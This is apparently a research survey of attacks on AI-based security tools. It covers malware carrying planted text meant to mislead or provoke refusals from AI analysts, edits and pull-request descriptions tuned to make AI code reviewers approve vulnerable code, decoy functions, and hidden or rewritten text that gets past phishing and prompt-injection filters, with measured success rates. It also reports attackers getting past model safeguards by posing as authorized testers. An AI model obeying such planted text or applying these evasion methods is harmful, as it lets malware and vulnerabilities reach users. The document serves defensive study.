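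In September 2026, ESET described a technique it named GuardBreaker, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The attack used a script in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, to download a program that installs further malware. The script included a comment that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI model analyzing the script to refuse before it reached the malicious code, but reports no test of whether any model did. The group had checked for ordinary analysis tools in other recent attacks, so it seems to have treated AI as another tool the defender might be running.

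### How often planted text works

Talos has published the broadest measurement of text that attackers wrote themselves. Fetterman traces the technique through 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, which belong to four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) reports this figure as the success rate of the techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording implies that the typical technique did worse.

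The 35% figure is hard to interpret further because neither the summary that opens Fetterman's post nor Cadieux's newsletter identifies the models, the number of runs or the scoring rule. If refusals counted as successes for the attacker, the rate for a tool that fails closed would be lower. Readers would also need to know how often the same models missed the same samples with the planted text removed. A rate per run can also hide large differences, since one technique might nearly always work on one model and never on another.

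Cadieux adds that the techniques range from simple comments to "template spraying", which targets specific language models. MANTLEMAZE also abuses flawed drivers, the low-level programs that control hardware, to switch off security software. For malware like this, which already has other ways past the defences, adding text with a one-in-three chance of misleading an AI analyst takes little extra effort.

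In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, was investigating a surge of scripts that relayed internet traffic through Workers, its service for running customers' small programs. In one script, it found thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems, in several languages. For the experiment in *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers scattered false safety notices through 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. They then asked seven models for verdicts, in 18,400 calls altogether. Cloudflare published the experimental design but not the names of the models.

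| Scripts | Share flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| All scripts, no planted notices | 67.3% on average |
| Notices make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 kilobytes | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 megabytes | 12–18% |

A few notices did the most damage to one of the cheaper models, cutting its detection rate from 90% to 67%. It missed at least a quarter of the scripts it had caught before, which is not far below the Talos figure. One flagship model flagged only about 67% of the scripts even without any notices, about the same as the cheaper model under attack. Large numbers of notices tended to raise detection instead, because the models began to treat the repetition as a sign of fraud.

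The result for files with less than 1% planted text probably exaggerates the effect of the notices. Twenty notices make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models missed most large files even without notices, so the low-percentage group probably contains many files that were already hard to judge. Comparing files of similar size is fairer, and in one size group a moderate number of notices raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

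File size affected detection far more than wording did. Cloudflare found that models missed malicious code inside large bundles of legitimate software, even when the whole file fitted into the context. But the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit the limits of particular models, which may have caused some of the misses on large files. Real pipelines have the same problem, and an attacker can exploit it without writing any deceptive text.

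The models also reacted to the language of the notices. One model flagged scripts with Russian notices 14 percentage points more often and described the notices as signs of manipulation. This counted as better detection because every script in the test was malicious or abusive. The model might be just as suspicious of harmless scripts with Russian comments, but the test included no harmless scripts and so could not measure this.

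With a thousand or more notices, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared results by how much of the file was planted text, so the 99% figure may overstate protection in practice. Suppose a tool inspects 100 malicious scripts, gets no valid answer on 20, and flags 79 of the other 80. Its detection rate among valid answers is about 99%, but if it lets scripts through when it gets no valid answer, it stops only 79 of the 100. Cloudflare warned that an attacker can defeat an automated defence by preventing it from issuing any decision.

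### Whether planted text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be in plaintext for the model to read it, even though an attacker can encrypt the rest of the malware. Cadieux calls the text "a highly stable detection surface" and advises security teams to treat commands to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear inside a program.

However, the text only has to be readable when it reaches the model, so a search of the original file could miss a sentence that is plain after unpacking. Defenders can avoid this by searching the extracted text that the model will receive.

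Recognizing the text is harder. A rule that looks for commands to AI systems would fit FRUITSHELL and Skynet well, but it might miss the false error messages in macOS.Gaslight, the repeated phrase in the npm package, and GuardBreaker's comment, which is a request about nuclear weapons. The notices that Cloudflare found were in several languages. Such a rule could also raise false alarms, because legitimate programs built on language models contain written instructions for those models. Cloudflare warned that a scanner might misclassify these programs because of their documentation.

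Scanners can also miss planted text that they could detect. A month after macOS.Gaslight was uploaded, none of VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect files without running them, had flagged it, even though the file contained the 38 messages. The engines may not have had a rule for such text, and adding one would be easy now that SentinelLABS has described it. Apple's built-in protection did recognize the sample, but by the fingerprint of that exact file, so the rule would have missed a slightly altered copy.

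The 84 Talos samples can't settle the question, because Talos looks for this kind of malware partly with CAIRN's search filter for text addressed to AI systems. Its collection will therefore consist largely of samples whose text a search can find, even if others exist. The filter is also public, so malware authors can check their wording against it.

The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Software can inspect every sentence that reaches the model, and an attacker who relies on written language can't avoid that inspection. Neither Fetterman's summary nor the newsletter gives figures for how many of the attacker's sentences a filter would catch or how many harmless files it would flag.

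### How often such malware reaches its targets

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of AI-related malware and found 12 of them (3%) in records from customers' protected computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies use to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, and Unit 42 concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection".

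That conclusion concerns a different use of AI. Unit 42 chose samples in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding. Seven of the 12 found on customers' computers were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used AI to help write it. Another was a fake recipe application. Unit 42 describes none of the 12 as containing text aimed at an AI analyst. The count reflects how widely these files spread, so it provides no success rate for planted text and isn't comparable with the 35% from Talos, which measures how well another group of files misled a model.

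The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. They cover the months after FRUITSHELL appeared, but end about a year before the PyPI packages and macOS.Gaslight. If any of the 405 samples was created after June 2025, it could not have appeared in the records, however widely it later spread.

Unit 42 also searched for exact file fingerprints, which change whenever an author alters a file, so a variant of a known sample could have reached a customer without being counted. Researchers can only collect malware that somebody has noticed, so a file that deceived every tool that examined it would probably be missing from the 405. The number of samples is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since the recipe application was a single sample but appeared in more than 50 organizations.

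The count does support a more limited conclusion. Palo Alto's products caught these samples by watching what programs did, running them in isolation and checking their digital signatures. A comment in the source code doesn't affect any of these checks. Socket similarly told SC Media that the planted text in the PyPI packages was "not a magical bypass against static detection". Planted text is most dangerous where a language model makes the decision alone, or where its verdict determines whether other checks run.

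### Refusals and adjustable safety rules

Malware that provokes a refusal gets through only if the tool fails open, meaning that it treats a missing answer as a pass. ESET therefore recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no single model be able to declare code safe. In a tool that fails closed, the nuclear-weapon request in GuardBreaker would have drawn attention to the script, because a download script has no innocent reason to contain such a request.

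Models also refuse legitimate security work, which is a problem for a tool that fails closed by holding files back. If its model refused at close to the rate that Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured for malware analysis, analysts would still have to do much of the work they bought the tool to avoid. Refusals were still a problem in 2026, when Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found that asking a model to reason for longer sometimes produced a weaker or blocked response.

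Delay can help an attacker even if the tool eventually reaches the right verdict. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, another Talos newsletter, agrees that a person should examine refused cases, but points out that an attacker may finish the attack in the time this takes. ESET similarly warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards steps that need human approval and exploit the wait. The harm depends on what happens to the file in the meantime. A package repository can keep a new release offline until someone has examined it, and with the PyPI packages that would have prevented thefts that began within about 20 minutes. But when an investigator is tracing an intruder who is already inside a network, the intruder can keep acting during the delay.

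Bianco proposes letting defenders adjust the safety rules. In his view, companies that rent a model from an outside provider also accept that provider's judgment about which material is too dangerous to analyse. He wants each security team to set limits suited to the threats it faces, and to be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily when someone with authority approves. The limits would be part of the software that the team runs around the model, which would still restrict what an AI agent may do.

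The main argument against loosening the rules is that attackers also claim to be defenders, so a model that relaxed its rules for anyone with a plausible explanation would relax them for attackers too. In June 2026, researchers at Sophos described a malware laboratory whose operators used AI agents to develop and test ways around security software. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), Sophos had seen people get past models' safeguards by claiming to be authorized testers in a number of cases over the past year. Those cases included attacks on government bodies in Mexico.

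Providers can respond by checking who the customer is, as OpenAI does for the access it reserves for approved defenders. This answers much of the objection, but it makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. The Shai-Hulud worm already searches infected computers for access keys to AI coding tools. Anyone who stole a key to a less restricted model would get the defender's permissions, unless the provider tied the key to a particular network or watched for unusual use.

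Looser rules would also help less against planted text than against ordinary refusals. Bianco's proposal would help analysts who need a model that will discuss malware, but the comments in GuardBreaker and the PyPI packages contain requests about nuclear or biological weapons. Removing a rule against malware analysis would leave the model just as likely to refuse those requests. Removing the rules on weapons would be worse, since a model that still mistook the comment for a user's request might try to answer it. In these cases, the defender needs a model that separates content from instructions and treats the planted request as part of the evidence.

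Adjustable safety rules would have no effect on a false assurance or a file too long to examine, and the fabricated errors in macOS.Gaslight do not depend mainly on safety rules either. Fail-closed handling covers more of these cases because it works against any attack that leaves the tool without a verdict. It also does not require the provider to trust the customer. The stronger reason for adjustable rules is that models refuse legitimate work even when nobody is attacking them, and each refusal adds to the queue that a fail-closed tool creates.

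## Code changes that hide a vulnerability from an AI reviewer

A vulnerability usually sits inside useful code, such as a missing length check in a function that reads image files. An attacker who wants the flaw to reach users can leave it in place and change the names, comments or code around it, or the accompanying description. In experiments on models from 2024 and 2025, such changes often switched the reviewer's verdict from "vulnerable" to "benign". Reviewers built on 2026 models have resisted most ready-made changes of this kind, but attackers who adapt their changes to the reviewer's objections still get some flaws approved.

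### The reviewer as a gate

On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains the altered lines, a title and a description. Before anyone merges the change into the shared code, the project runs automatic checks, for example to confirm that the program still builds. An AI reviewer is another check that reads the altered lines and the description, may search the rest of the project, and either approves the change or asks for corrections. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI took part in reviewing one in seven pull requests by late 2025.

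Some projects treat the AI's comments as advice for a human reviewer, while others use the AI's verdict to decide whether code is merged. In the second case, an attacker only needs the AI to label vulnerable code "benign". Training a model to withhold harmful material gives little protection against this, because that verdict contains no harmful material.

Reintroducing a flaw that a project has already fixed takes an attacker little effort, because the code's public history contains the vulnerable lines and a working exploit may already exist. Alexopoulos and colleagues regard this case as favourable to the defender, because a reviewer with access to the history can look up the original fix.

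### Why surface details change the verdict

Language models learn from code that people wrote for other people, where a function named for a length check usually does check a length. A model that relies on names and comments will therefore often be right, and this takes less work than following a value through a program to see whether it can exceed a limit. When Sun and colleagues removed comments and compiler directives from unaltered functions, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B caught 1,685 flaws instead of 1,552, so text that never runs had been affecting its verdicts.

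Familiar code can mislead a model in a similar way. *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, a paper by Bernstein, Beste and colleagues for the security conference NDSS, describes an "abstraction bias" in which models recognize a common programming pattern, assume it works as usual, and overlook a small bug that changes what it does.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured the effect of context alone by giving eight models identical code and varying its stated author, the wording of the task, or the reported result of an earlier scan. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version. The average gap between the two was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author. Attackers can seldom change the wording of the task, which had the largest effect, because the defender normally writes it. But a simulated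 attack that forged the other kinds of context still suppressed up to 97% of earlier detections.

The alarming versions raised recall and false alarms by nearly equal amounts, so they did not make the models better at finding flaws. Models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the problem. Context seems to change how readily a model flags code more than how well it analyses the code. Flaws that require reasoning about a program's behaviour were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognizable pattern. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which left models little room to reason and may have exaggerated the effect.

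Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar tendency to flag code as vulnerable. They showed six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, sometimes adding a statement that the file was free of a particular flaw. With neutral wording, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, and the false assurance reduced this to 88.8%. The rate for the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. But with neutral wording, Opus also flagged 88% of the repaired files. In a sample of those flags, more than half identified other genuine bugs. When the researchers checked Opus's correct verdicts on vulnerable files, they found that 46% gave the wrong reason.

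An AI reviewer that rejects a vulnerable change for the wrong reason still blocks the merge. But this detection is fragile, because the contributor can truthfully answer the mistaken objection without fixing the real flaw.

### Edits that leave the flaw in place

Sun and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets, removed duplicates, and asked six models to label each function as vulnerable or benign. They then made four kinds of edits to the functions that a model had correctly labeled vulnerable. The edits involve names, comments, other text that the compiler ignores, and code that can never run. One kind has two variants, so they tried five attacks on each of these functions.

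The edits contain text tuned by automated search to make a model more likely to judge the code benign. The same text works on many functions, so an attacker can reuse it. Sun and colleagues considered three levels of access. In the white-box case, the attacker tunes the text on the model that will judge the code. In the other two cases, the attacker tunes it on a different model and relies on it also working on the target. This is necessary when the target is available only through its provider's service, or when its weights are public but tuning on them takes too much computation for most attackers. Tuning one attack on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters took about 20 hours on a high-end processor.

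In the table below, "direct" marks the white-box attacks. For the transfer attacks, the researchers tuned the text on a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The last three columns combine all five attacks.

| Model | Attack | Clean recall | Union success | Complete resistance | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transfer | 31.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 31.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
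| CodeAstra | Transfer | 69.1% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| CodeAstra | Direct | 69.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Transfer | 99.0% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Direct | 99.0% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Transfer | 22.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | Transfer | 46.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Transfer | 73.6% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 41.2% |

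CodeAstra, a small model specialized in finding vulnerabilities, detected them in 3,454 of the original functions. All but four of those detections failed under at least one of the five direct attacks. Text that the researchers had prepared without access to GPT-4o made it miss 87% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

StarCoder2's 99% recall, the highest in the table, may mean little. Sun and colleagues report false-alarm rates for the other five models but not for StarCoder2, so readers can't tell whether it recognized the flaws or flagged nearly everything. In the transfer tests, one attack variant flipped 87% of StarCoder2's detections, while the other four each flipped at most 4%. Without that variant, StarCoder2 would have looked like the most robust of the six models.

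GPT-5-mini did much better than the others, with no single variant flipping more than 28% of its detections. GPT-5-mini and CodeAstra were the two models mentioned earlier that flagged most harmless functions. That tendency can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's result, because CodeAstra lost nearly all its detections.

However, GPT-5-mini faced only transferred attacks, which were tuned on other models. To check whether their source model had been too weak, Sun and colleagues tuned the name changes on the larger Qwen model instead. The success rate against GPT-5-mini rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%, which is some evidence that it is robust. But on the larger Qwen model itself, transferred name changes flipped 27% of detections, while directly tuned ones flipped 93%. If the gap is similar for GPT-5-mini, its 56% resistance overstates its robustness, but outsiders can't run the direct attack without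 the model's weights.

Transferred attacks can succeed more often than direct ones. Against Llama, comments tuned on the other model flipped 64.5% of detections, while comments tuned on Llama itself flipped 42.0%. The search for effective text sometimes stalls, so an attacker with full access to the target model would do best to also try comments tuned on another model.

### How much of the effect is deliberate

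The large gap between tuned and random text mentioned earlier, 91.5% against 13.2%, comes from comments shown to the larger Qwen model. The gap is much smaller for names. Transferred names flipped between 1% and 35% of detections, depending on the model, and random renaming flipped between 7% and 30%. Much of the apparent success of transferred names may therefore come from models changing their verdict in response to any unfamiliar name.

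The edits pushed verdicts toward "benign". Every harmless function that a model had labeled benign kept that label after the edits, which would be unlikely if the edits had only made the verdicts more random.

An attacker might not need tuned text against models this weak. In a comparison outside their main test, Sun and colleagues tried a simple prompt injection containing a ready-made answer, which flipped 55% to 99% of detections. Developers have since trained models to resist this kind of injection, so the range is a poor guide to how current products would perform.

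### What the figures leave out

Sun and colleagues could not fully prove that the edited programs behaved as before. When they checked the edits with a parser, about 99.5% introduced no new syntax errors. Of 1,434 functions that CodeAstra had caught, all still compiled after four of the five attacks, and 90.9% did after the fifth, renaming. They couldn't run the functions, because a function taken out of its project lacks the rest of the program. Apart from renaming, the edits add only text that the compiler drops or code that can't execute, so they seem unlikely to change behaviour, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

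Most of the figures also come from a single run. Sun and colleagues repeated only the direct attack on names, using three different sets of functions for the tuning. The average success rate was 81% on CodeAstra, 31% on Llama and 18% on StarCoder2, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. For Llama, the main results list 43% for the same attack, so the run they chose to report was fairly successful. Differences of that size don't affect the conclusion that most of these models are fragile, but they do matter when ranking models only a few points apart.

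The experiment tests a model on its own, without the other checks a project might use. Tuned text often looks like gibberish, so a person or an automatic style checker might notice it. Conventional static analysis, which applies fixed rules to a program's structure, generally ignores comments and reassuring variable names, so the edits would leave most of its findings intact, although it misses many flaws for other reasons. A reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code also has evidence that these models lacked.

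The models are also old, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025. Sun and colleagues' results show that a model can have good recall on a standard benchmark and almost no resistance to evasion, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a reviewer that a company would buy in late 2026.

### Decoy code

An attacker can also leave the vulnerable function untouched and add other code that distracts the model from it. Language models use a calculation called attention to set how much each part of a text affects the processing of the rest. *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* (Li, Li and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) introduces Flashboom, an attack in which the attacker finds functions that attract unusually high attention and adds them to vulnerable programs.

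The researchers' main test used five open models and 128 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. To help the defender, they showed the model the original contract with its flaw explained before each audit. They counted an attack as successful if a model that had reported a vulnerability in the original reported none in the altered version.

| Model | Flashboom | Random functions added | Reassuring names |
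|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| Mixtral | 27% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemma | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| CodeLlama | 96% | 33% | 70% |
| Phi-3 | 17% | 0% | 2% |

The decoys worked far better than random functions on every model, so added length alone doesn't explain the result. The paper's headline figure, 96% for CodeLlama, is based on only 27 contracts because CodeLlama had missed most of the vulnerabilities even before the attack. New names also easily misled CodeLlama.

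When Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to name the actual flaw, even if it reported something else, the attack success rates against Mistral, Mixtral and Phi-3 rose to 58%, 42% and 36%. An audit full of irrelevant warnings may mislead a developer as much as one that reports no problems, because it looks thorough.

Results in other languages were less clear. On 100 C and C++ samples, the decoys hid the vulnerability from Phi-3 every time, compared with 42% for random functions. On 100 Python samples, the decoys hid it from CodeLlama 98% of the time, but reassuring names did so 99% of the time and random functions 88%. Because CodeLlama changed its verdict so readily, the Python results offer little information about any particular attack.

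The decoys transferred unevenly to GPT-4o, whose internals the researchers couldn't examine. The best one made GPT-4o miss the vulnerability in 55% of cases, but most worked in fewer than 5%. An attacker without feedback would have trouble knowing which to use. Li and colleagues also tried the attack on GitHub Copilot, a widely used programming assistant, but with only one contract. Copilot found seven flaws in the original contract, including the serious one. After the attack, it listed ten others but not the serious one. The vendors the researchers notified acknowledged the problem and began working on fixes.

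Li and colleagues attribute the misses to lost attention, and they found that attention on the vulnerable function fell when the attack worked. The explanation is plausible, but adding a function changes much else about the input, so the drop in attention may not have caused the misses. The tests cover only short programs, and the threat model assumes that the developer uses no conventional scanner.

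### Pull-request descriptions that bias the review

An attacker can use a pull request to argue for the change, and if the AI reviewer accepts that argument, its verdict depends partly on the attacker's claims.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would catch reintroduced vulnerabilities, using 33 known ones from 20 real projects. They reversed each fix in a private copy of the project and submitted the result to the AI reviewer that the project used, either Anthropic's Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review product. When the changes were described neutrally, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. A separate bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four approvals.

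Standard false claims almost never worked. The researchers tried eight combinations of fixed templates on each vulnerability, for a total of 264 tests, and only one combination turned a rejection into an approval. That approval disappeared when they repeated the review five times. In some cases the claims hurt the attack, because the reviewer detected that the description contradicted the code or treated an appeal to authority as suspicious.

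Descriptions that another language model wrote for the specific change did much better. The first draft passed in 15 of 33 cases, and the total rose to 32 after the attacking model revised its text in response to rejections, up to ten times. One description included a bogus mathematical proof that the flaw was impossible, and the reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. Each revision cost less than $2.

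Four of the 32 changes would have passed anyway, so the text reversed 28 of the reviewers' 29 original rejections. Removing the description and, where necessary, the comments and commit messages (the notes saved with each step of the change) made all 28 fail review again, which confirmed that the text had caused the approvals. But in repeated reviews of the same text, the approvals held only 76% of the time for Claude Code and 66% for CodeRabbit.

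The result depends heavily on the attacker refining the text against a private copy of the reviewer, so that the real reviewer would see only the final version, with no record of earlier rejections. This is realistic for an open-source project that publishes its review settings, but would be harder against a company's internal tool. The researchers also prevented Claude Code from running the programs it reviewed, so it had less chance to test claims than some reviewers do.

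*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of persuasion on newer models. It tested eight review agents on 1,062 pull requests that reintroduce known flaws, with 15 kinds of misleading description. The agents' standard instructions didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the change and identified the flaw more than 80% of the time for two types of injection vulnerability, in which a program treats an outsider's input as a command. For use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, they did so only 30% and 20% of the time, respectively.

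Those rates don't describe ordinary pull requests, because Melo and colleagues started with 2,250 pull requests and kept only those that had fooled at least one of two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. Both are also among the eight models tested, so the selection itself makes their results poor. The large difference between injection and memory errors suggests that much of the problem is that models already struggle to find flaws, and misleading text makes this weakness easier to exploit.

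### Evidence from newer reviewers

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added various comments, including false claims that a security team had approved the code. The comments caused no statistically significant drop in detection for any of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with the main set of misleading comments, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. Three weaker open models, which caught between 53% and 72% of the flaws, were no easier to mislead.

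The test was large enough to reveal a loss of ten percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The flaws were also easy to find. Most programs had between 15 and 60 lines and a single flaw that conventional static analysis could detect. Thornton wrote the comments once and never revised them in response to a model, which makes them similar to the templates that failed against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. His results agree with those of Alexopoulos and colleagues on unrevised text, and they don't contradict the much higher success of revised text.

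In October 2026, Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested revised text against newer models in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. They assembled 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit, from 132 projects. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and both could run code. An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the change and the exploit still worked on the approved version, which is a stricter test than the compilation checks that Sun and colleagues used.

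| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised descriptions, as in Alexopoulos and colleagues | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Fixed descriptions, as in Melo and colleagues | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Misleading comments, as in Wu and Nita-Rotaru | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Revised code | 20.8% | 15.7% |

Newer models are only one possible reason for the fall from 97% to 8% for revised descriptions. Gong and colleagues allowed five rounds instead of eleven and told the reviewer to inspect every change independently. They also revised the text within a single pull request, so the reviewer could see its earlier objections, whereas the attackers in the original experiment rehearsed in private. Someone would have to repeat the private rehearsal against Sonnet 5 to separate these explanations.

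Attacks that revised the code were harder to stop. The contributor responds to an objection by changing the program to fix the problem the reviewer described while keeping the vulnerability in another form. The reviewer checks the repair, finds that it works, and takes this as evidence that the whole change is safe. Reading the comments or descriptions more carefully wouldn't help, because the described problem really has been fixed.

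Some of these successes were ordinary misses, since Sonnet 5 approved 10 of the 159 changes on first submission, with a neutral description and no revisions by the attacker. Of the 149 it initially rejected, 23 (about 15%) later passed. Misleading comments got only two changes approved in five rounds, fewer than the neutral submissions got in one, which suggests that the comments may have made rejection more likely.

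The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When Gong and colleagues gave the attacker only the verdict, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 11.9%. Adding the location of the problem raised it to 15.7%, and the full explanation raised it to 20.8%. Honest contributors need the same explanations to repair their code, so withholding them would make the reviewer less useful.

Attackers did best when they could revise the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, succeeding 44.0% of the time against Sonnet 5. Adding only the rewritten description or only the replies produced no statistically clear gain. Text that had little effect on its own was more persuasive when it accompanied a real but incomplete repair.

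Gong and colleagues then repeated the 33 successful code-revision attacks with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, as the reviewer, and it stopped 18. Sonnet 5 stopped 20 when it also had to run conventional static analysis and resolve the confirmed findings. Neither arrangement rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes. Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers selected attacks that had beaten Sonnet 5 once, and some might have failed on a second attempt against the same reviewer.

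## Evasion of phishing filters and prompt-injection detectors

Because phishing filters and prompt-injection detectors only label text, they have little else to check a doubtful case against. Attackers also have more freedom in altering text than code, since an altered program must still run, while a phishing email only has to persuade its recipient and a prompt injection only has to influence the model that processes it. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, repeated rewriting got about half of spam messages past GPT-4o, and text planted in phishing pages misled GPT-5 about 40% of the time when its prompt gave no warning. Criminals already send millions of emails with hidden text, but there is little public evidence of how often these emails get past language-model filters.

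### Three gaps between the filter and the reader

An attacker can try to evade a phishing filter by rewording a message without changing its meaning. Filters learn what phishing usually looks like, and their instructions often list typical signs. One prompt in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) lists urgency, poor grammar and an unprofessional structure. A calm, well-written email can ask for a password without showing any of these signs.

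Attackers can insert invisible characters into a word or replace its letters with lookalikes, so that a person sees the ordinary word but the model receives a different sequence of tokens. Microsoft (2026) explains that an invisible character inside a familiar word can split it into fragments that rarely appear in a classifier's training data. Attackers can also write a whole message in invisible characters, so that software receives it but people don't see it.

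An email can also contain text that the mail program never displays. A filter that processes the email's source then classifies the visible lure together with paragraphs of hidden, harmless text. Spammers in the early 2000s added innocent words for the same reason, but hiding the text lets an attacker add thousands of words without making the message look odd. Cisco Talos monitored this practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and found that hidden text can also cause errors in identifying an email's language, which can indirectly affect the filter's verdict.

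### Rewriting spam until the filter accepts it

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested how well rewritten messages evade a filter when the attacker gets feedback. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as filters, and attacked only messages that the filter had classified correctly. In their main attack, language models analyzed why the filter had flagged a message and revised it in response, for up to eight rounds. A further check rejected versions whose meaning had changed too much. A simpler variant skipped the analysis.

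The table gives attack success rates on the study's two spam datasets, one of which consists of text messages.

| Attack | Text messages, Llama 3 | Text messages, GPT-4o | Other spam, Llama 3 | Other spam, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting guided by analysis | 63.5% | 51.5% | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| Simpler rewriting | 74.0% | 25.3% | 75.4% | 44.1% |
| Injected instructions | 38.1% | 0% | 67.3% | 0.7% |
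| Preset rewording | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Preset changes, such as typos and synonyms, almost never worked. Injected instructions worked on Llama but rarely on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to rank a developer's instructions above text from elsewhere. That training did not protect against rewriting, because a rewritten message contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

The rates for rewriting probably overstate how often spam would succeed. Sultana and colleagues found that rewriting often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, so some messages may no longer have been harmful. They note that a spammer could put the link back, but they did not measure how many messages would still get past the filter. The simpler attack on Llama has another problem, because it reduced many messages to fragments of the original that the similarity check still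 accepted.

The attack cost about seven cents per message with GPT-4o, or one and a half cents for the simpler variant. That is expensive if every recipient gets a unique email but trivial if one message goes to thousands. The researchers also tested the successful messages on a smaller classifier not used in the attack. It missed 82% to 99% of them, although it also missed about 10% of unaltered spam.

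Emails rewritten without feedback evaded detection much less often. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase 189 phishing emails in professional language while keeping every request in the original. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 caught virtually all of the original emails. After the rewriting, GPT-4o missed 4.2%, Claude 12.7% and Grok none. The two studies used different messages and models, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The low miss rates here are more informative about real phishing because the rewritten emails still contained the original requests.

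### Text addressed to the filter

Hasan and colleagues then added six kinds of planted instructions to the 189 rewritten emails, which produced 1,134 test cases. Claude missed 2.9% of them and GPT-4o missed 1.1%, so both did better than on the rewritten emails without planted instructions. The planted text seems to have made the phishing easier to detect. Grok did slightly worse than it had without the instructions, missing 1.6%.

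In a separate test with one kind of planted instruction and 1,000 original phishing emails, Grok missed 12.3%, but the set included emails that the models would have missed anyway. Without planted instructions, Grok's accuracy on the same phishing emails and an equal number of safe ones was only 88%, so ordinary errors may account for much of the 12.3%.

The results were much worse for filters that judge websites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, then made 2,000 versions of them, each with one of 25 messages planted in one of eight places. Each of four models received the page's source, a screenshot and the web address. Without planted text, all four recognized every page as phishing. The researchers tried a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt from earlier phishing research, and their own defence, InjectDefuser.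 They also measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-visited websites.

| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False alarms, minimal prompt | False alarms, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
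| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

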